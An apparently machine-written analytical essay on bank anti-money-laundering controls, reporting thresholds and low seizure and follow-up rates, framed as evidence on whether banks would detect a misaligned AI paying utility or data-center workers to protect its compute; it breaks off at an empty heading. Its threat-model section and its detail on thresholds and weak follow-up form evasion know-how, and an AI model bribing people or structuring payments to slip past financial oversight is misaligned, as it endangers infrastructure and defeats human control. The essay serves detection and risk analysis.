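# The low yield of bank anti-money-laundering monitoring as a guide to detecting payments from an AI to infrastructure workers

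## How banks look for illicit payments, and where an AI's payments would enter

Anti-money-laundering (AML) controls are the legal duties of banks and other firms to identify their customers, monitor transactions and report suspicions to the authorities. Money laundering is making the proceeds of crime look like legitimate funds. In the United States, these duties come mainly from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, administers the act and serves as the country's financial intelligence unit (FIU), the national body that receives and analyzes the reports. Most countries have an FIU, and the division of labor is much the same everywhere, with private firms monitoring transactions and the state investigating.

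Firms file millions of these reports a year, yet official estimates put the share of criminal money that authorities seize at about 2% or less. Some people infer from this gap that banks would also miss the payments if an AI system with goals its makers never intended began paying the people who run power stations, water works or data centers. Whether they are right depends largely on what banks do with a payment.

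### One payment through the US system

Suppose a small consulting company sends $8,000 by bank transfer to a technician at an electricity utility. For six years, the technician's account has received little besides a salary every two weeks.

Banks start collecting information when a customer opens an account, long before the transfer. According to GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a review by the audit agency of Congress, a bank must collect at least a name, date of birth, address and identification number, and use them to verify the customer's identity. For a company, it must also identify a person who manages the business and anyone who owns 25% or more of it. The bank uses this information and the stated purpose of the account to build a risk profile, a rough description of what is normal for that customer. The federal government was building a second source on company owners, a registry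 at FinCEN, but a rule of August 2026 permanently ended US companies' duty to report their owners there, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, 2026). If the consulting company is a shell, an investigator will therefore rely heavily on what its bank recorded.

The transfer also leaves a record, whether or not anyone finds it suspicious. Banks must keep identifying information on every funds transfer of $3,000 or more. FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed cutting that figure to $250 for some cross-border transfers but withdrew the proposal in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*.

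The next step is transaction monitoring, in which software and staff check customers' payments for patterns associated with crime. The fullest public description is in the manual that US bank examiners use, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* (FFIEC is the council through which the federal bank regulators agree on how to examine banks). In the simplest version, a small bank prints a daily list of transactions that meet one condition, such as cash deposits between $7,000 and $10,000, and an employee reads it. Large banks run automated systems. Some apply fixed rules in layers, such as one set for all retail customers and a finer set for those with direct deposits. Others adapt, comparing each customer's activity with their past activity and with that of similar customers. Each bank chooses its own filters and dollar thresholds. Tellers and other employees can also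 refer activity that looks wrong to them, and a bank that receives a grand jury subpoena about a customer should review that customer's account.

A filter for cash would miss the $8,000 payment, and so would a filter for risky foreign countries. A system that compares customers with their own history might well flag it, since this account has never received anything like it. That would produce an alert, which is a transaction or customer that the bank has marked for internal review before it reports anything to anyone.

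A human reviewer then looks at the customer's profile and perhaps searches for the consulting company online. Most odd payments have innocent explanations. FFIEC mentions house sales, inheritances and gifts as things that set off the software, and a utility technician's side consulting would be another innocent explanation. The bank has no duty to investigate or confirm an underlying crime, which is law enforcement's job. So the reviewer only has to decide whether the payment makes sense, and an invoice for "site assessment" may be enough to close the alert.

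If the reviewer isn't satisfied, the question goes to whoever decides on filing a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report of suspected crime from a firm to the authorities. The legal test is in the federal regulations, at eCFR's *§ 1020.320 Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*. A bank must report a transaction, or a set of them, that adds up to at least $5,000 if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect any of the following:

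- The money comes from illegal activity, or the transaction is meant to disguise money that does.
- Someone designed the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's own requirements.
- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after looking at the facts.

The technician's $8,000 could realistically qualify only under the last of these, unless the bank knew something about where the consulting company got its money. FFIEC calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment," and examiners mostly check that a bank has a sound process for making it. In October 2025, FinCEN (2025) and the bank regulators told banks in writing that they need not document a decision not to file. Two banks could in good faith reach different decisions about the same payment, and the one that did not file might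 have no written reason on record.

The $5,000 figure has exceptions. FFIEC lists a $25,000 threshold for known criminal violations where the bank can't identify a suspect, and no minimum where the bank's own insiders are involved. The insider rule doesn't cover a corrupt utility worker, because he is an insider at the utility, not the bank. Banks may also report smaller sums voluntarily.

Under eCFR's *§ 1010.311 Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency*, a bank must file a currency transaction report (CTR) on any cash transaction of more than $10,000, whether or not it is suspicious. The bank must add together a customer's cash transactions in one business day if it knows of them. The report is due within 15 days, under eCFR's *§ 1010.306 Filing of reports*. Our transfer involves no cash, so the bank would not file a CTR. If the technician had received $12,000 in banknotes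 and deposited it all at once, the bank would have filed one. If he had deposited $6,000 on each of two days to avoid the report, he would have committed a crime called structuring, and the bank would have had to file a SAR if it suspected this. But FinCEN and the regulators pointed out in 2025 that deposits near $10,000 are not enough on their own to require a SAR.

These thresholds may be raised. GAO reported a FinCEN analysis which found that doubling both would have cut CTR filings by 65% and SAR filings by 21% in 2018. Lawmakers of both parties want an increase. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reports that FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, told them in July 2026 that the Treasury's leadership was discussing one. *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still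 considering it in September, and would also take into account how long a bank has known the customer. That could matter here, because a bank knows a customer with six years of salary deposits very well. FinCEN separately proposed in April 2026 to judge banks' programs more by their results than by their paperwork, but the law firm Orrick concluded in *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) that this would not change the programs' essential structure.

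### After the report

If the bank does file a SAR, it includes a written account of what looked suspicious, and the report goes into FinCEN's database. The law forbids the bank to tell the technician or the consulting company that the report exists.

Investigators at federal, state and some local agencies can search that database directly, and did so for about 133,000 cases in 2018, according to GAO. The FBI also screens all the reports electronically and passes on the results, so a report can in principle start a case without anyone first searching for a name. About every two weeks, FinCEN also sends banks a list of people under investigation, and the banks have 14 days to report any matches in their records. An investigator who already suspected the technician could therefore find his account even if no bank had thought his payments strange.

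A SAR mostly works as a lead. An investigator uses it to learn which accounts exist, subpoenas the bank for the underlying records, and builds a case on those. If the case holds up, prosecutors may bring charges and a court may order the money forfeited. By then, the report's role is often no longer visible. GAO surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated that 72% of those who conducted investigations between 2015 and 2018 had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in that work, compared with 44% of those who worked on prosecutions. Officials told GAO that, because of the secrecy rules, some of the prosecution staff may not have known their case had drawn on a SAR.

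A SAR doesn't normally stop the payment. The US regulation doesn't require a bank to hold the money during a review, and the filing deadlines would make little sense if it did. A bank has 30 days to file after it first detects facts that may call for a report, or up to 60 if it can't identify a suspect. FFIEC interprets this period as starting when a reviewer concludes that the activity is suspicious, not when the software raises an alert. So if the $8,000 arrives on March 1 and the reviewer reaches that conclusion on April 10, the bank has until May 10 to file, ten weeks after the technician got the money. In urgent cases, such as an ongoing laundering scheme, the bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately, but someone has to recognize the urgency first.

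A bank also doesn't have to close the account, no matter how many SARs it files on the customer, as the credit union regulator confirmed in NCUA (2021). Some banks choose to close such accounts, but law enforcement sometimes asks a bank to keep one open so that investigators can continue watching it.

In Europe, the report is supposed to come before the payment. Under the EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, a firm that knows or suspects that a transaction is related to criminal proceeds or terrorist financing must hold it until it has filed a report and followed any instructions from the FIU. If the FIU raises no objection within three working days, the firm may go ahead after weighing the risks (Better Regulation, *Article 71 Refraining from carrying out transactions*). A companion directive requires member states to give their FIUs the power to suspend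 a transaction (Lawplayer). The EU reporting duty covers all suspicious transactions (Springlex, 2024), while the American one begins at $5,000. The new rules may not be applied evenly, since EU lawmakers conceded in the regulation's preamble that countries had never applied the earlier ones consistently (EUR-Lex). Still, a European bank would have a real chance to block the technician's payment if it suspected the payment in the first place.

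### Four ways to measure success

Critics and defenders of bank monitoring often cite different numbers. Suppose 1,000 payments include 10 illicit ones of $10,000 each. Monitoring flags 50 payments, 4 of which are illicit, and the bank reports all 4. An investigator follows up one of them, finds that most of the money has already been moved, and seizes the $2,000 still in the account.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
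|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Illicit payments as a share of all payments under watch | 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1% |
| Detection rate | Share of illicit payments that monitoring flags | 4 ÷ 10 = 40% |
| Precision | Share of flagged payments that are in fact illicit | 4 ÷ 50 = 8% |
| Interception rate | Value seized or frozen, divided by the value of all illicit money | $2,000 ÷ $100,000 = 2% |

The system in this example flagged 40% of the illicit payments, but the investigator recovered only 2% of the money. The share of payments flagged can't be worked out from the share of money recovered, which is the interception rate. That rate would still be 2% if monitoring had flagged all ten payments and the investigator had recovered only $2,000, or if the bank had flagged nothing and the police had found $2,000 of the money while searching a house.

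Precision is also hard to interpret because it depends on the base rate as well as on the quality of the monitoring. Suppose the same 10 illicit payments were among 10,000, and the software still flagged 40% of illicit payments and about 4.6% of innocent ones. It would still catch 4, but the larger number of innocent payments would produce around 464 false alarms, and precision would fall from 8% to under 1%.

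The example also assumes that the number of illicit payments is known to be ten, but a real bank doesn't know how many it missed. It can try to estimate precision by checking how its alerts turn out, but the detection rate and the interception rate both require the total number of illicit payments, which nobody has counted. FFIEC's manual acknowledges that a bank can't detect and report every potentially illicit transaction that passes through it.

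### Where an AI's payments would enter

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Suppose such an AI can plan, write and handle money as well as a capable person but can't yet do physical work. It runs on chips in data centers, which need electricity, cooling and people to replace parts. To protect that supply, or to damage someone else's, it would need people to do the physical work. The most useful would be those who already have a badge or a login, such as a substation technician, a night guard or a contractor who services the cooling plant. The AI might deceive them, threaten them or simply pay them.

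Writers on AI risk have described this dependence on human help for some years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), imagined an AI that orders proteins by email and bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is behind the request to mix them. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), suggested that AIs could recruit human allies to rent servers and acquire property on the AIs' behalf. Paying utility or data center staff is a narrower case of the same idea.

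An AI bribing infrastructure workers isn't everyone's main worry. In the route to catastrophe that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought most likely, described in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, AI systems are already designing and running factories, data centers and much critical infrastructure before anything goes wrong. An AI in that position would need to bribe far fewer people. The bribery scenario applies to an earlier period, or to places where people still control the infrastructure.

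In that period the AI's money would have to pass through something like the chain above. The technician's $8,000 could be a payment from the AI. This kind of payment can be called a recruitment payment, because it buys a person's act, access or silence. Unlike the proceeds of a finished crime, the money behind it may be clean until the payment is made.

The first obstacle for the AI is customer identification, since it has no date of birth or Social Security number. It would need a legal identity, which it could get from a human accomplice, steal, or obtain by having somebody register a company. It might not need one if a real business had already authorized it to pay invoices. The bank would then have correctly identified its customer, and the customer would be honest. Using a money transmitter wouldn't avoid the rules altogether, because such firms must report suspicious transactions too,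 under eCFR's *§ 1022.320 Reports by money services businesses of suspicious transactions*. A bank would not have to report a single payment under $5,000 unless it formed part of a larger suspicious total.

The technician's own bank is the second place where someone might notice the payments, since it sees money arriving that doesn't fit his history. It may even know from his payroll deposits that he works for a utility, but it doesn't know which areas he can access there and has no particular reason to ask.

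The pessimistic inference is that because banks catch almost none of the dirty money that moves through them, they would not catch an AI's payments to infrastructure workers either. The usual evidence for the premise is an estimate of the share of criminal proceeds that is intercepted. But the conclusion is about detection, and about a kind of payment those estimates were never meant to cover.

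## The share of criminal money that is seized

The best-known estimate of the interception rate, about 0.2%, comes from *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011), a report by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). The report mainly estimates how much money crime generates worldwide and how much of that criminals launder. It derives the interception rate almost in passing, by dividing one number by another. Many people have quoted the result since, usually without those two numbers.

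### How the UN got to 0.2%

UNODC found that 38 of the 62 countries it looked at had seized a total of about $3.1 billion in connection with money laundering, in 2010 or the latest year with data, and this total is the numerator of the share. The data came from the US State Department's reports on international narcotics control and the accounts of two American funds that hold forfeited assets, one at the Justice Department and one at the Treasury. Authorities in North America made more than 80% of the seizures by value, which leaves less than $620 million for the rest of the world.

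The denominator is $1.6 trillion, or 2.7% of world GDP, UNODC's best estimate of the money available for laundering in 2009. UNODC pooled earlier estimates, whose methods vary widely, rather than measuring the amount itself. Some researchers have asked police officers and business people what share of each crime's proceeds offenders launder. Others have looked for unexplained gaps in countries' balance of payments, or for more cash in circulation than the legal economy seems to need. UNODC reviewed the weaknesses of each approach and concluded that there was no gold standard.

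"Available for laundering" leaves out money that offenders spend. UNODC modeled this in detail only for cocaine, assuming that traffickers spend about as much as an average person and launder the rest. On that assumption, 92% of wholesale profits were available for laundering but only 46% of retail profits, because street dealers spend much of what they make. Overall, about $53 billion of the $84 billion in profits was available.

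UNODC published several other totals as well, and each gives a different rate for the same $3.1 billion:

| Total for 2009 | Amount | Share seized |
|---|---|---|
| All criminal proceeds | $2.1 trillion | 0.15% |
| All proceeds available for laundering | $1.6 trillion | 0.19% |
| Proceeds of transnational organized crime | $870 billion | 0.36% |
| Transnational organized crime's proceeds available for laundering | $580 billion | 0.53% |

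The uncertainty in UNODC's $1.6 trillion estimate affects the rate less than the choice of row does. UNODC's range of $1.2 trillion to $2.3 trillion gives rates from 0.26% down to 0.13%. Including tax and customs offenses would lower the rate further. UNODC thought they would bring the amount laundered to around 5% of world GDP or slightly more, and at 5% the share seized would be about 0.1%. That 5% is the top of the "consensus range" of 2% to 5% that the head of the International Monetary Fund put forward in 1998.

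UNODC compared its result with seizure rates for drugs. Authorities were seizing more than 20% of the world's illicit opiates and more than 40% of its cocaine. UNODC asked whether launderers were really so much smarter than traffickers or whether something was wrong with the control system. It mostly blamed countries that had not properly implemented the existing rules.

The comparison with drug seizures is weaker evidence against bank monitoring than it appears. The drug figures are shares of the quantity produced, not of its value. UNODC estimates that cocaine that cost about $1 billion to produce sold for $85 billion at retail, so a ton lost near the farm costs traffickers far less than a ton lost close to the buyer. Cocaine is also illegal wherever a customs officer finds it, whereas an investigator who finds $50,000 in a bank account still has to show where it came from.

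### Higher and lower estimates

The European figures are about ten times higher. *Does crime still pay?* (2016), a report by the EU police agency Europol, estimates that member states froze 2.2% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014, about €2.4 billion a year, and confiscated 1.1%, about €1.2 billion a year. Freezing an asset stops its owner from moving it while a case is open, and confiscation takes it permanently.

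The tenfold difference probably overstates how much better European police were at freezing criminal money. If €2.4 billion was 2.2% of criminal proceeds in the EU, the total was about €110 billion. Europol also cited UNODC's estimate that criminal proceeds reach 3.6% of GDP worldwide. EU output in those years was roughly €13 trillion, so the same rate would put criminal proceeds at about €470 billion and the frozen share at about 0.5%.

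This is still more than the 0.15% in the first row of the table, most likely because UNODC's count of seizures was incomplete. The EU alone was freezing €2.4 billion a year, or about $3.2 billion at the exchange rates of the time, which was more than five times the annual amount UNODC had found in the whole world outside North America. Seizures may have grown a little in between, but UNODC had figures for only 38 countries, and only for seizures linked to money laundering.

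Europol estimated the share again in September 2023. According to Paulic, in *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion*, it compared seized funds with the estimated yearly profits of nine criminal markets, which ranged from €92 billion to €188 billion, and got a share of between 2.2% and 4.4%. Both ends of the range imply seizures of a little over €4 billion. Europol added that even €188 billion was undoubtedly an underestimate and that the true share was below 2%, which would require criminal profits above about €205 billion. Profits may well be that high, since the nine markets don't cover all crime, but the figure of below 2% is Europol's judgment rather than a calculation, and Europol conceded that no fully reliable data exist.

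In January 2026, a working paper from the Cypriot presidency of the EU Council similarly put organized crime's income at at least €139 billion a year and the confiscation rate below 2%, according to Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%*. The €139 billion is almost exactly the midpoint of Europol's 2023 range, so both figures may come from the same evidence. The paper's rate is for confiscation, while Europol's 2023 figures were for seizures. EU states confiscated only about half of what they froze in 2010–2014, so a confiscation rate below 2% could mean a seizure rate of up to about 4%.

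Ronald Pol, a persistent critic of AML policy, gives the lowest estimate. In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), he put the policy's effect on criminal finances at less than 0.1%. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), he writes that authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal money a year. Banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, over a hundred times the amount intercepted, and pay another $8 billion in penalties.

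Pol wrote that the data are "poorly validated" and that his findings can't be definitive. In an earlier article, *Uncomfortable truths?* (Pol, 2018), he called the share of criminal funds seized or forfeited only an interim proxy for effectiveness. His $3 billion figure is very close to UNODC's $3.1 billion from a decade earlier, so the difference between his 0.1% and UNODC's 0.2% comes almost entirely from his dividing by a larger total.

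The cost comparison also wrongly counts only recovered money as a benefit. UNODC described the main purpose of AML laws as letting authorities follow the money to the underlying crimes and dismantle the groups behind them. In Pol's comparison, an investigation that breaks up a trafficking ring and recovers $20,000 would count as $20,000. His more basic criticism still applies, however. He argued that AML policy has never had specific, measurable goals for reducing crime, so nobody can show that spending the $300 billion reduces it.

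Many of the other published estimates repeat the UN figure. *Money Laundering and Whistleblowers* (Spagnolo and Nyreröd, 2021) states that authorities seize and freeze less than 1% of proceeds laundered through the financial system, which is nearly UNODC's own wording. A paper from FREE Policy Briefs credits the 0.2% figure to the World Bank but cites the 2011 UNODC report for it. *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps* (El Khoury, 2026), a review in the IMF's magazine, still uses a 1998 estimate for the total, 2% to 5% of GDP. None of these sources adds a new count of seizures or a new estimate of criminal money.

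### How far to trust the totals

Specialists in this field tend to distrust the totals altogether. Levi, Reuter and Halliday (2018), in *Can the AML/CTF systems be evaluated without better data?*, concluded that there are no credible estimates of the amount laundered, globally or nationally, or of most of the specific harms that AML controls are meant to avert. (CTF stands for counter-terrorist financing.)

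Michael Levi (2020), in *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences*, gave some of the reasons. Researchers know little about how much offenders earn from many kinds of crime, or how much of their income they save rather than spend. Researchers also have trouble distinguishing places where money stops briefly from places where it ends up. If the same $1 million passes through a shell company in one country and a property purchase in another, two national estimates may both include it.

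Levi called the global figures "facts by repetition" and saw no evidence that anyone uses them as a baseline for judging whether AML policy works. He thought agencies prefer to announce only the amounts they have seized because they would find comparing those amounts with the global figures demotivating and bad for their public image.

The critics are right that 0.2% isn't a measurement, and the difference between 0.2% and 1% shouldn't be given much weight. But authorities could be seizing a large share of criminal money only if the errors were enormous and all lowered the estimate. With seizures of $3.1 billion, a worldwide rate of 10% would require a total of $31 billion, and UNODC's estimate for cocaine alone was $53 billion. The count of seizures was probably too low as well, but even with five times the seizures and half the $1.6 trillion, the rate would be about 2%.

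### Seizure and detection

A low interception rate is much weaker evidence of how often banks notice criminal money. UNODC itself did not clearly distinguish detection from seizure. In its chapter on economic effects, it wrote that less than 1% of the money being laundered is "detected," and in its conclusions it repeated the sentence almost word for word with "seized" instead.

Money that a bank detects may still not be seized, for several reasons. Investigators follow up only a minority of banks' reports, and by the time they do, the money may have left the account. If it is still there, the authorities need legal grounds to freeze it and then to keep it, which means tying it to a crime. According to Europol, EU states ultimately confiscated only half of what they had frozen.

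Other evidence suggests that recovery is a weak point in its own right. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the intergovernmental body that sets global AML standards and assesses how well countries perform. Its *Critical measures needed to fight money laundering and terrorist financing* (2025) reported that almost 80% of the countries in FATF's network had low or moderate effectiveness at recovering assets. A country could have excellent transaction monitoring and still be in that group.

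Levi pointed out that identifying and recovering criminal proceeds often takes longer than a year, while the statistics are annual. A court may confiscate a house in 2014 because of a fraud committed in 2008. Dividing one year's confiscations by the same year's criminal income therefore compares money from different crimes.

The opposite problem is that authorities seize a lot of money that banks did nothing to help them find. Police may find cash in a car, for example, or an informant may lead them to a warehouse. The two American funds in UNODC's count take in property forfeited in federal cases, whether or not a bank's report played any part. North America supplied over 80% of the $3.1 billion used as the numerator of the most quoted rate, so that total probably includes a good deal of money that no bank flagged.

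Ferwerda's *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy* (2018) tried to isolate what AML policy had added. He asked all 27 countries then in the EU how much they confiscated from money launderers. Only Bulgaria, Cyprus and Latvia gave usable figures, and each averaged about €3 million a year. Most convictions in those countries were for laundering the proceeds of the offender's own crimes. A court might have confiscated that money anyway for the original crime, so he counted only the share that matched convictions for laundering somebody else's money. Scaled to a hypothetical country of 10 million people, this came to about €470,000 a year, with a range from €15,000 to €1.04 million.

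Ferwerda put the costs at about €44 million a year, mostly for supervisors and for the private sector's own work. The resulting ratio of more than 90 to 1 is only weak support for Pol's ratio, because the private-sector figure rests on a single Dutch estimate for 2007, the range for supervision runs from €0.3 million to €112 million, and Ferwerda offered the numbers for illustration only. His method is more useful here than his result, because it shows that the total authorities confiscate from launderers can be much larger than the part they confiscate because of AML policy.

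A little algebra shows how loosely the two rates are connected. Measure everything by value. Let *d* be the detection rate, *r* the share of flagged money that authorities go on to seize, and *o* the money they seize without any flag from a bank, as a share of all criminal money. The interception rate *i* is then

*i* = *r* × *d* + *o*, which means that *d* = (*i* − *o*) ÷ *r*.

To get from the interception rate to the detection rate, one needs both *r* and *o*, and none of the estimates above comes with either. Suppose the interception rate is 2%. The detection rate then depends heavily on what one assumes about the other two, as these invented cases show:

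| Share of seized money that a bank had flagged | Share of flagged money that authorities seize | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100% | 2% |
| Half | 10% | 10% |
| Half | 2% | 50% |
| A tenth | 50% | 0.4% |

The detection rate can be higher than the interception rate, as the two middle rows show, or even lower, as the last row shows.

Counting by value also limits what the share can show about recruitment payments, because a few large cases can make up most of the money seized, while small payments hardly affect the total. Paulic reports Europol's finding that more than 60% of criminal networks in the EU use corruption, and that the bribes cost them virtually nothing compared with the profits they bring in. The share of criminal money seized would therefore be almost the same whether banks and police caught all of those bribes or none of them.

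### Deterrence and the price of laundering

AML controls might also work by deterring crime. If a fraudster gives up because he can't see how to get the money out, he adds nothing to either the amount seized or the total amount of criminal money. Strong deterrence could even coexist with a low interception rate, if the only people still laundering money were very good at it.

The number of crimes that the controls prevent can't be counted, but launderers' prices give a rough idea of how much trouble the controls cause. *Name Your Price*, a study of 90 large US criminal cases between 2007 and 2024, found that professional launderers charged a median commission of 9% of the money. The median was 7% for drug trafficking and for fraud, and 25% for cybercrime. European authorities confiscate an estimated 1% or 2% of criminal proceeds, so a criminal who hires a professional loses several times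 more to the launderer than the average criminal loses to confiscation.

Much of that expense would be unnecessary without AML controls. Levi notes that banks might have accepted such funds before governments made laundering a crime. In his account, criminals pay to be able to use the money in the legal economy with less fear of losing it. If banks were known to miss practically everything, it would be odd for people to pay 9% to get past them. The fees are therefore some evidence that the chance of detection is higher than the interception rate suggests, or at least that criminals believe it is.

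Launderers' prices are an imprecise measure of that risk, though. Ferwerda (2026), in *The money laundering market*, argues that launderers can charge relatively high prices partly because they have local monopolies. A criminal can't easily shop around for a launderer, and those he finds tend to be specialists. Some of the 9% must also pay for ordinary work, such as moving cash and running companies. The 90 cases all reached the criminal justice system, so launderers who were never caught may charge quite different prices.

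High fees don't necessarily prevent much crime, either. Ferwerda describes demand for laundering as relatively inelastic, meaning criminals keep buying it when the price rises, because they eventually need it to spend what they make. The cocaine trade can absorb a 7% commission because its margin is very large, with UNODC's $84 billion in gross profits coming from $85 billion in sales.

Some offenders can avoid laundering. *To Launder or Not to Launder* (Haak, 2025) models this choice mathematically, assuming that dirty income has some value unlaundered because its owner can spend or invest part of it directly. The higher that value, the less a criminal loses by not laundering the money, and the less AML policy can deter him. UNODC's cocaine model suggests that street dealers could use more than half of their profits for living costs, while wholesalers could use only 8%. Stricter bank controls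 would therefore deter wholesalers much more than street dealers.

Some evidence suggests that criminals move their laundering elsewhere when controls tighten. Alessandro Peri of the University of Colorado Boulder and his colleagues studied the effects of stricter AML rules in Caribbean tax havens. According to *Money laundering*, a summary from USI, one of the universities involved, offshore links declined but laundering increased in the United States. The money went into real estate and into front companies with few employees and inflated revenues. The researchers estimated that the shift could add $14 billion to the value of US business, about a tenth of the country's annual market in illegal drugs. CU Boulder (2026) reports that the use of front companies rose more in areas with heavy drug trafficking, although Peri describes the evidence as indirect.

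This is good evidence that criminals notice the controls and change their plans in response. It's weaker evidence that the controls reduce crime, since criminals mostly responded by laundering money elsewhere. In laboratory markets for illegal goods, University of Wyoming economists similarly found that enforcement at the point of sale reduced trade more than seizing laundered profits did (*The relative effectiveness of law enforcement policies aimed at reducing illegal trade*, 2021). The experiment is only suggestive, because its participants risked much less than real traffickers do.

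Levi judged in 2020 that nobody could yet conclude that AML measures had substantially reduced any type of crime. Ferwerda's 2018 table of costs and benefits gives a figure for only one of its six benefits, the €0.47 million in confiscations, and lists the others, including less laundering and fewer underlying crimes, as "unknown."

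## What becomes of suspicious activity reports

Seizures come at the end of a long process, and some of the earlier steps are also recorded. In the United States, some banks have counted their alerts, FinCEN counts the reports it receives, and one group of federal investigators counts how many of its cases began with a report. These figures make it possible to follow a report much of the way from the bank to the courtroom.

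### From alert to inquiry

The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey of 19 of the institute's member banks, has the fullest count of the early steps. The institute lobbies for large banks and considers the American reporting rules outdated, so it had an interest in showing wasted effort. The data are also nine years old.

In 2017, the 19 banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 SARs, roughly one for every 25 alerts. Some of the banks also recorded whether investigators contacted them about a report. At the median bank in this group, investigators followed up on 4% of SARs. The average follow-up rate for CTRs was 0.44%.

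Multiplying the two steps gives about one inquiry for every 625 alerts. If the $8,000 transfer to the utility technician had set off an alert at one of these banks, and had looked no more suspicious than the average alert, the chance of a report would have been about 4%, and the chance of an investigator asking the bank about it less than 0.2%. This calculation is rough because it applies a median from some of the banks to all 19, and doesn't account for reports that cover several alerts or that start with a teller's suspicion instead of an alert.

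Investigators showed no more interest in the customers whom banks watched most closely. The 19 banks rated about 2.36 million customers as high risk. They filed SARs on a median of roughly 6% of these customers, and investigators inquired about 0.3%, or around one in 20 of those with a report.

Inquiries to the bank don't capture every use of a SAR, because an investigator can read it in FinCEN's database without the bank knowing. The share of SARs that were useful to someone was therefore probably higher than 4%. Further investigation is a broader measure than contact with the bank, but Europol reported in 2017 that European authorities investigated only about 10% of suspicious transaction reports further.

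### How many reports investigators open

The number of SARs has grown since the banks' survey. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*, firms filed 4.8 million SARs that year (about 13,000 a day), up from 4.3 million in 2022. They also filed 21.5 million CTRs (about 59,000 a day).

Investigators never look at most CTRs. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that firms filed more than 167 million of them in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and that law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of these in FinCEN's portal during the same period. The share is low partly because the recent reports had not been available for long, but even among CTRs from 2014, which had been available for nine years, agencies had opened only 7.6%.

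The 5.4% figure could be too high or too low. It leaves out agencies that copy the whole database into their own computer systems, which accounted for 61.4 million of the 63.9 million searches in 2025, by FinCEN's count. GAO tried to fill this gap for 2023 alone and found that agencies had opened less than 3% of the ten-year stock of reports through either route.

Access records can overstate or understate how many reports people use. A portal user can download 5,000 reports in one batch and read none of them, and the tax investigators' system records an access whenever someone loads a page that includes a currency transaction report (CTR). But a user can also read a report's main details on the search results screen without leaving a record of access.

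A low rate for CTRs also shows little about how well banks recognize crime, because most of the cash transactions CTRs report are lawful. Investigators open SARs more readily. GAO found that agencies opened SARs about structuring (splitting up cash to avoid a CTR) in the portal more than 450,000 times a year, while firms reported over 900,000 instances of structuring a year. Some of those 450,000 must be repeat visits to the same report, but the gap between SARs and CTRs is still large. The structuring figures also suggest that a CTR can be useful even if no one reads it, because the filing requirement pushes some criminals into behavior that banks do find suspicious.

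### Origination and association

Arguments about whether this reporting is worthwhile tend to rely on figures from IRS Criminal Investigation (IRS-CI), the branch of the tax service that investigates tax fraud and related financial crimes. IRS-CI is one of the few agencies that count both investigations that *originate* from a filing, meaning the filing started them, and investigations *associated* with a filing, meaning one exists on the main suspect, whatever started the case.

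The two counts give very different results, as IRS Criminal Investigation's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* shows:

| IRS-CI cases, fiscal 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| Agents searched the filings | 94.0% |
| Main suspect had at least one filing of any kind | 88.6% |
| Main suspect had a SAR | 79.7% |
| Main suspect had a CTR | 66.8% |
| Case originated from a filing | 11.7% |
| Case originated from a SAR | 10.4% |
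| Case originated from a CTR | 1.1% |

The last two rows are calculated by multiplying the 11.7% by the shares of originated cases that IRS-CI reports began with a SAR (89.3%) and with a CTR (9.2%).

Whether an association means anything depends on how many people have filings anyway. If a restaurant owner deposits more than $10,000 in cash after a busy weekend, his bank files a CTR whether or not IRS-CI suspects him of paying his staff off the books. Many suspects in tax cases run businesses, so it isn't surprising that two-thirds of them have a CTR.

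The figure for SARs is harder to dismiss, and it shows that banks' suspicions fall more heavily on people whom investigators later pursue. SARs covered almost 80% of IRS-CI's main suspects. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so if each of the 4.8 million SARs in 2025 had named a different adult, they would have covered about 2% of adults, and ten years at that rate would have covered about 18%. Some reports name several people, which would raise the population figure, but a great many would have to do so to close the gap.

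However, some of that association may arise because investigations lead to SARs. A subpoena may prompt a bank to review a customer's account and file one. IRS-CI's figures don't separate SARs filed before the case from those filed after.

Origination has the opposite weakness, because it probably gives the reports too little credit. Suppose an agent gets a tip about the restaurant, then finds two SARs on the owner and opens a case. The case would presumably count as originating from the tip, though the agent might not have opened it without the SARs.

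The gap between the two measures has also widened. In fiscal 2022, 15.8% of cases originated from a filing and 84.2% had one on the main suspect, according to Accounting Today's *IRS turns to bank data to investigate tax criminals*. By 2025, the first share had fallen by about four percentage points and the second had risen by about four. Someone could therefore cite an official statistic and its trend to argue either that the system is improving or that it is failing.

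### Critics and defenders

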